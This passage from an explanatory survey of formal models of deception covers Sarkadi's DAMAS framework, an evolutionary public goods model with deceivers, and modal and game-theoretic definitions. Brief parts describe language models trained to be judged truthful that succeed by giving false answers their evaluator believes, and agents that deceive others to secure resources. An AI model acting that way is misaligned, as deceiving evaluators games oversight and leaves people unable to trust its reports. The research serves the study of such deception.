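|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in *AI Deception* | Inferred | Inferred from a reasonable response | Left out |
| Belief misalignment | Known from the prompt, but not used in the score | Estimated by a language model | Left out |
| Four Bridges | Known from the prompt | Not measured | Not tested |

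Four Bridges could include a test of intention. Experimenters could guarantee the informed agent its own food room and see whether it still proposed the death room to others. If it stopped, it had been proposing the death room to secure the food room for itself. The test is worth trying because deception seems to have gained the agents little so far. The informed agent ended up alone with food in 91 per cent of all runs, and this rate varied little between honest and deceptive behaviour.

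## How researchers choose between the models

Like the measures used for language models, every formal model described so far leaves something out. Some researchers want to combine the missing parts in one large framework, while others prefer to keep their models small and choose among them according to the question.

### Sarkadi's case for combining models

Sarkadi wants the large framework. His argument runs as follows:

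1. Deception is a process at several levels: reasoning inside each agent, communication between agents, and patterns of behaviour across a society.
2. What happens at one level affects the others.
3. A model of a single function, such as a speaker's choice of message, leaves those effects out.
4. To explain deception, researchers therefore need to combine models of all the levels.

Sarkadi compares this to David Marr's argument that the chemistry of neurons cannot by itself explain what a mind does. Sarkadi accepts that researchers may use simple models to isolate a process and study its properties, and that laboratory studies of robots have to isolate factors to produce significant findings, but he objects to stopping there.

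The premises don't fully support the conclusion. If small models leave out how the levels interact, researchers have to model the interaction, but they could do this one link at a time. Ward and colleagues, for example, connected belief and intention to payoffs without also modelling a society.

### DAMAS

Sarkadi calls his proposed framework DAMAS. It would have two groups of models and a set of tools for explaining their results.

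Models in one group would describe individual interactions, including what goes on in each agent's mind. The simplest case is a seller who deceives a buyer with a forged inspection sticker. In counter-deception, the buyer notices the forgery but pretends to be fooled, perhaps to get the seller to say more. Sarkadi also includes self-deception, where one agent is both deceiver and target.

Models in the other group would simulate societies. They would take the agents' reasoning as given and show which behaviour spreads when many agents can deceive, investigate or trust one another. Sarkadi distinguishes several deceivers working on one target, one deceiver with several targets, and populations in which anyone can be a deceiver or a target.

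The tools are for intelligence analysts, who currently compare rival explanations of suspicious events by hand, which Sarkadi describes as tedious. The tools would turn a simulation into competing stories about who did what and why, and use arguments to connect each story to the evidence.

DAMAS would use both families of models, logics to formalise the agents' arguments and payoff models to identify situations in which agents act purely on costs and rewards.

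DAMAS was only a proposal when Sarkadi wrote in 2024. The most similar existing system is JaCaMo, a general programming framework with separate layers for agents, their environment and their organisations. Sarkadi also lists published models that would fit into DAMAS but still need to be connected: eight of one-way deception, three of deception across a society, two of self-deception and one of counter-deception, which he marks as preliminary.

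Research outside the literature he surveys may already fill some of the gaps. Since Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* in 1985, economists have studied how trust between a deceiver and a target changes over time, a topic he writes that nobody has explicitly explored.

### A society of deceivers

One of the society models on Sarkadi's list comes from *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), which treats shared knowledge as a public good. On a website where car owners report on dealers, for example, some people write honest reports, some only read them, and some post fake ones while appearing to contribute.

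The model is a public goods game with a population of 100. In each game, five agents can pay 1 each into a pool. The pool triples, and the players share it equally, whether or not they paid. If all five pay, each gains 2. If one keeps her money while the others pay, she gains 2.4, so everyone has a reason to free-ride. Agents can also stay out of the game and receive 0.3.

Defectors refuse to pay openly, and punishers can fine them. Deceivers also pay nothing but pass for cooperators, so only interrogators can catch them. Deceiving has a cost of its own, which the model takes from interpersonal deception theory. It is the sum of two terms:

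- mental effort: (number of agents to convince) × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)
- leaked evidence: (number of interrogators) × (1 − skill) × 0.8

Trust is the share of the population that does not openly defect. Skill is the deceiver's ability to communicate and is set to 0.5. Interrogators lose 0.5 for every cooperator or deceiver they question, plus another 0.5 × (1 − skill) for every deceiver, to account for punishing those they catch. The model multiplies all these losses by 4/99, the chance that a given agent is in the same game.

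Suppose the population consists of 40 cooperators, 20 defectors, 20 deceivers, 10 interrogators and 10 peer-punishers, who pay to fine each defector individually. Trust is then 0.8. A deceiver has to convince 80 agents, so the cost is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12, or 0.48 after scaling. An interrogator's cost is 35, or 1.41 after scaling. The formulas give these average payoffs:

| Strategy | Pays into the pool? | Other costs and income | Payoff |
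|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | No | Fines from punishers | 1.51 |
| Deceiver | No | Effort and leaked evidence | 1.30 |
| Cooperator | Yes | A small tax that funds punishers and interrogators | 0.77 |
| Peer-punisher | Yes | Cost of fining defectors, less a share of the tax | 0.26 |
| Interrogator | Yes | Cost of questioning and punishing, less a share of the tax | −0.59 |

In this population, agents who police the others would do better not to play, and deceivers get far higher payoffs than cooperators.

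Agents then tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally try one at random. The researchers compared a finite strength of imitation with an unlimited one, under which an agent always adopts the better strategy. Each run started with only defectors and lasted 100,000 games, and they averaged 1,000 runs for each condition.

They tested six versions of the game. Some versions include pool-punishers, who pay a fixed amount in advance towards punishing defectors, or hybrids, who both interrogate deceivers and punish defectors. The table shows the percentages of agents that contributed and that free-rode; the rest stayed out of the game.

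| Strategies added to cooperating, defecting and staying out | Finite imitation: contributed, free-rode | Unlimited imitation: contributed, free-rode |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher | 99, 0 | 99, 0 |
| Both kinds of punisher, deceivers | 19, 62 | 20, 62 |
| Pool-punishers, interrogators, deceivers | 19, 59 | 19, 59 |
| Peer-punishers, interrogators, deceivers | 20, 60 | 20, 60 |
| Pool-punishing hybrids, deceivers | 14, 60 | 13, 60 |
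| Peer-punishing hybrids, deceivers | 28, 49 | 77, 16 |

Without deceivers, peer-punishers take over and nearly everyone contributes. Adding deceivers ends this cooperation, and open defectors become common again too. Cooperation recovers only when imitation is unlimited and the same agents both punish defectors and interrogate deceivers case by case. Even then, the share of these hybrid agents varies widely between runs, with a mean of 74 per cent and a standard deviation of 28 points.

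Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that societies should regulate shared knowledge in a decentralised way. Their real-world example is Silk Road, an illegal online market where users could check what sellers had said before and received rewards for exposing bad ones.

Some of the results follow directly from the formulas. *The evolution of deception* reports that deception wins, even against peer-punishing hybrids, as communicative skill approaches its maximum. Both terms in the cost of deceiving contain (1 − skill), so the cost is zero for a perfectly skilled deceiver. The definition of trust also, oddly, includes deceivers among the trustworthy. In a population without open defectors, trust is therefore complete and deceiving takes no effort, however many deceivers there are. As a result, the model cannot show deception reducing the trust it depends on.

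The simulations partly support Sarkadi's argument. Neither peer-punishing hybrids nor unlimited imitation restores cooperation on its own, so a researcher who studied only one of them would have missed their combined effect. But the two interact within a single level. The agents send no messages and hold no beliefs about one another, so Sarkadi's criticism of payoff models applies to this model too. He could answer that DAMAS assigns beliefs to the other group of models. To support his second premise, though, he would need a case where a detail of what agents believe changes the outcome for the society.

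### The case for leaving things out

Many modellers simplify on purpose. Their argument also has premises:

1. To learn what a factor does, a researcher has to change it while keeping everything else the same.
2. This is easiest in a model with few parts, where the researcher can often prove the result.
3. Every added part brings numbers that somebody has to choose, usually without data.
4. With enough such numbers, a model can produce almost any outcome, so agreement with the facts says little in its favour.

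Kartik's work on lying costs adds only one parameter to the mechanic's cheap-talk game, so the cost of lying must be the reason the buyer learns so much more.

*The evolution of deception* uses a model with 17 parameters, so testing just two values for each would take 131,072 combinations. Its clearest finding, that cooperation collapses when deceivers enter, comes from adding one strategy and keeping everything else fixed. The next comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers added interrogators and removed peer-punishers in the same step. They took most of the punishment parameters from earlier models. They left calibration against data on human lying, in which a few people tell most of the lies, to future work, and they describe their results as a proof of principle.

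A small model can also be easier to compare with evidence. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) combined a theoretical model with a comparative study of primates to examine one possible source of deception, other individuals' willingness to cooperate. According to The Conversation's *The evolution of lying*, they concluded that people's ability to lie convincingly may result directly from their cooperative nature.

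Van Ditmarsch openly leaves out the intention to deceive, and Sobel acknowledges that his formula treats all wrong states alike. Neither presents his model as a full account of deception, so pointing out that it is incomplete does not refute it.

Researchers who start with rich models often simplify them when they build applications. Trencsenyi and colleagues classified 15 applications of hypergames as practical, meaning that researchers had tested them in realistic settings. Nine of these used simplified versions of the theory.

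The main weakness of simple models is that they may leave out a factor that changes the result. For example, a researcher who tested peer-punishing hybrids only under finite imitation would conclude that they help a little, but under unlimited imitation they transform the outcome. Simple models are safest when researchers have some reason to think the omitted factors would not change the answer.

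### Models for working and learning agents

Some researchers choose a model based on whether they can build it into software. Heidenreich wanted formal definitions to help software agents act in untrustworthy environments, but found that steps were still missing between the modal definitions and a working agent. For example, to apply the definition of a lie, a buyer's software agent would have to determine whether the seller believes his statement is false and what he intends, but the agent can observe only what he says.

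The problem is smaller when the agent is the one lying, because its designer can store its beliefs and goals in a form the program can read. Sarkadi reports that Panisson and colleagues built such an agent in 2018, which can choose whether to lie, bullshit or deceive.

An agent that learns its behaviour from rewards may have no such list of beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore consider existing work in both game theory and symbolic AI, which includes the logics, insufficient for learning agents in general. Their 2023 paper makes this claim in one sentence and cites four works, all about epistemic logic or belief-desire-intention agents, which give little support to the part about game theory. Their own definition implies a better reason, which is that a standard game can represent an agent that learns a policy that benefits it, but needs something extra, such as their tests of behaviour,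 to establish what the agent believes or intends.

Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, in *Honesty is the best policy*, again find no overarching theory of deception for learning agents in games. They also ran experiments with language models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful. A model can do well at this by giving false answers that its evaluator believes.

### How surveys sort the field

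Recent surveys divide the subject in different ways, depending on what their authors want to do with it. *AI Deception* compares four approaches to defining deception:

- Semantic definitions look for false statements. They miss deception by other means, and they have trouble separating it from hallucination.
- Intentionalist definitions require an aim to mislead. Some researchers take a language model's written reasoning as evidence of its aims, but it is uncertain whether that reasoning reflects genuine intentions.
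- Game-theoretic definitions treat deception as a rational strategy. Besides assuming full rationality, they are less suited to settings with onlookers or changing norms.
- Functionalist definitions, such as the survey's own, cover a single bluff better than a long deception that adapts to the victim, at least in their basic form.

The survey extends its definition to cover a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth. Its criticism of semantic definitions does not apply to the modal logics, which classify a statement by what the speaker believes rather than by whether it is false.

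*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts formal work by what researchers can do with it. Causal games and decision theory help explain when misleading messages change beliefs and payoffs, and evolutionary models when lying or bullshitting is stable in a population. Argumentation frameworks make the rules of a dialogue explicit, so a program can check for manipulation.

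Trencsenyi and colleagues compare hypergames with other ways of modelling players who reason differently. Models that assign each player a depth of reasoning are simple but offer little insight into why the depths differ. Epistemic game theory, which includes Harsanyi's types, describes beliefs about beliefs in detail but only partly explains where the differences between players come from. In their survey, the researchers found few uses of hypergames in high-level planning and suggest that this may be because hypergames lack a formal language.

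For language models, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* likewise makes the choice of definition depend on the question. The same approach works for the car sale, where each question calls for a different model and each model requires an assumption:

| Question | Model | Assumption it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Was this a lie? | Modal logic of belief, intention and communication | The modeller already knows what the seller believes and intends |
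| What will she now believe? | Dynamic epistemic logic | The modeller decides in advance how she treats what he says |
| How sure will she be? | Bayesian model with types | She starts with a probability for each kind of seller and knows how each kind talks |
| Will he lie? | Sender-receiver game with lying costs | Both know the payoffs, and each correctly anticipates the other's strategy |
| Can he exploit the limits of her reasoning? | Interactive POMDP | The modeller lists every kind of seller she can imagine |
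| Did a trained sales program deceive her? | Structural causal game | The observer has the right causal model, and believing means acting as if certain |
| Will deception spread among sellers? | Evolutionary game | Sellers copy whatever pays, and the modeller sets the cost of deceiving |
| Can a computer work out her beliefs quickly? | Logic of public announcements | Everyone hears every statement |
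| Can a computer plan a deception without solving a game? | Path planning against a fixed observer | The victim never suspects a trick |
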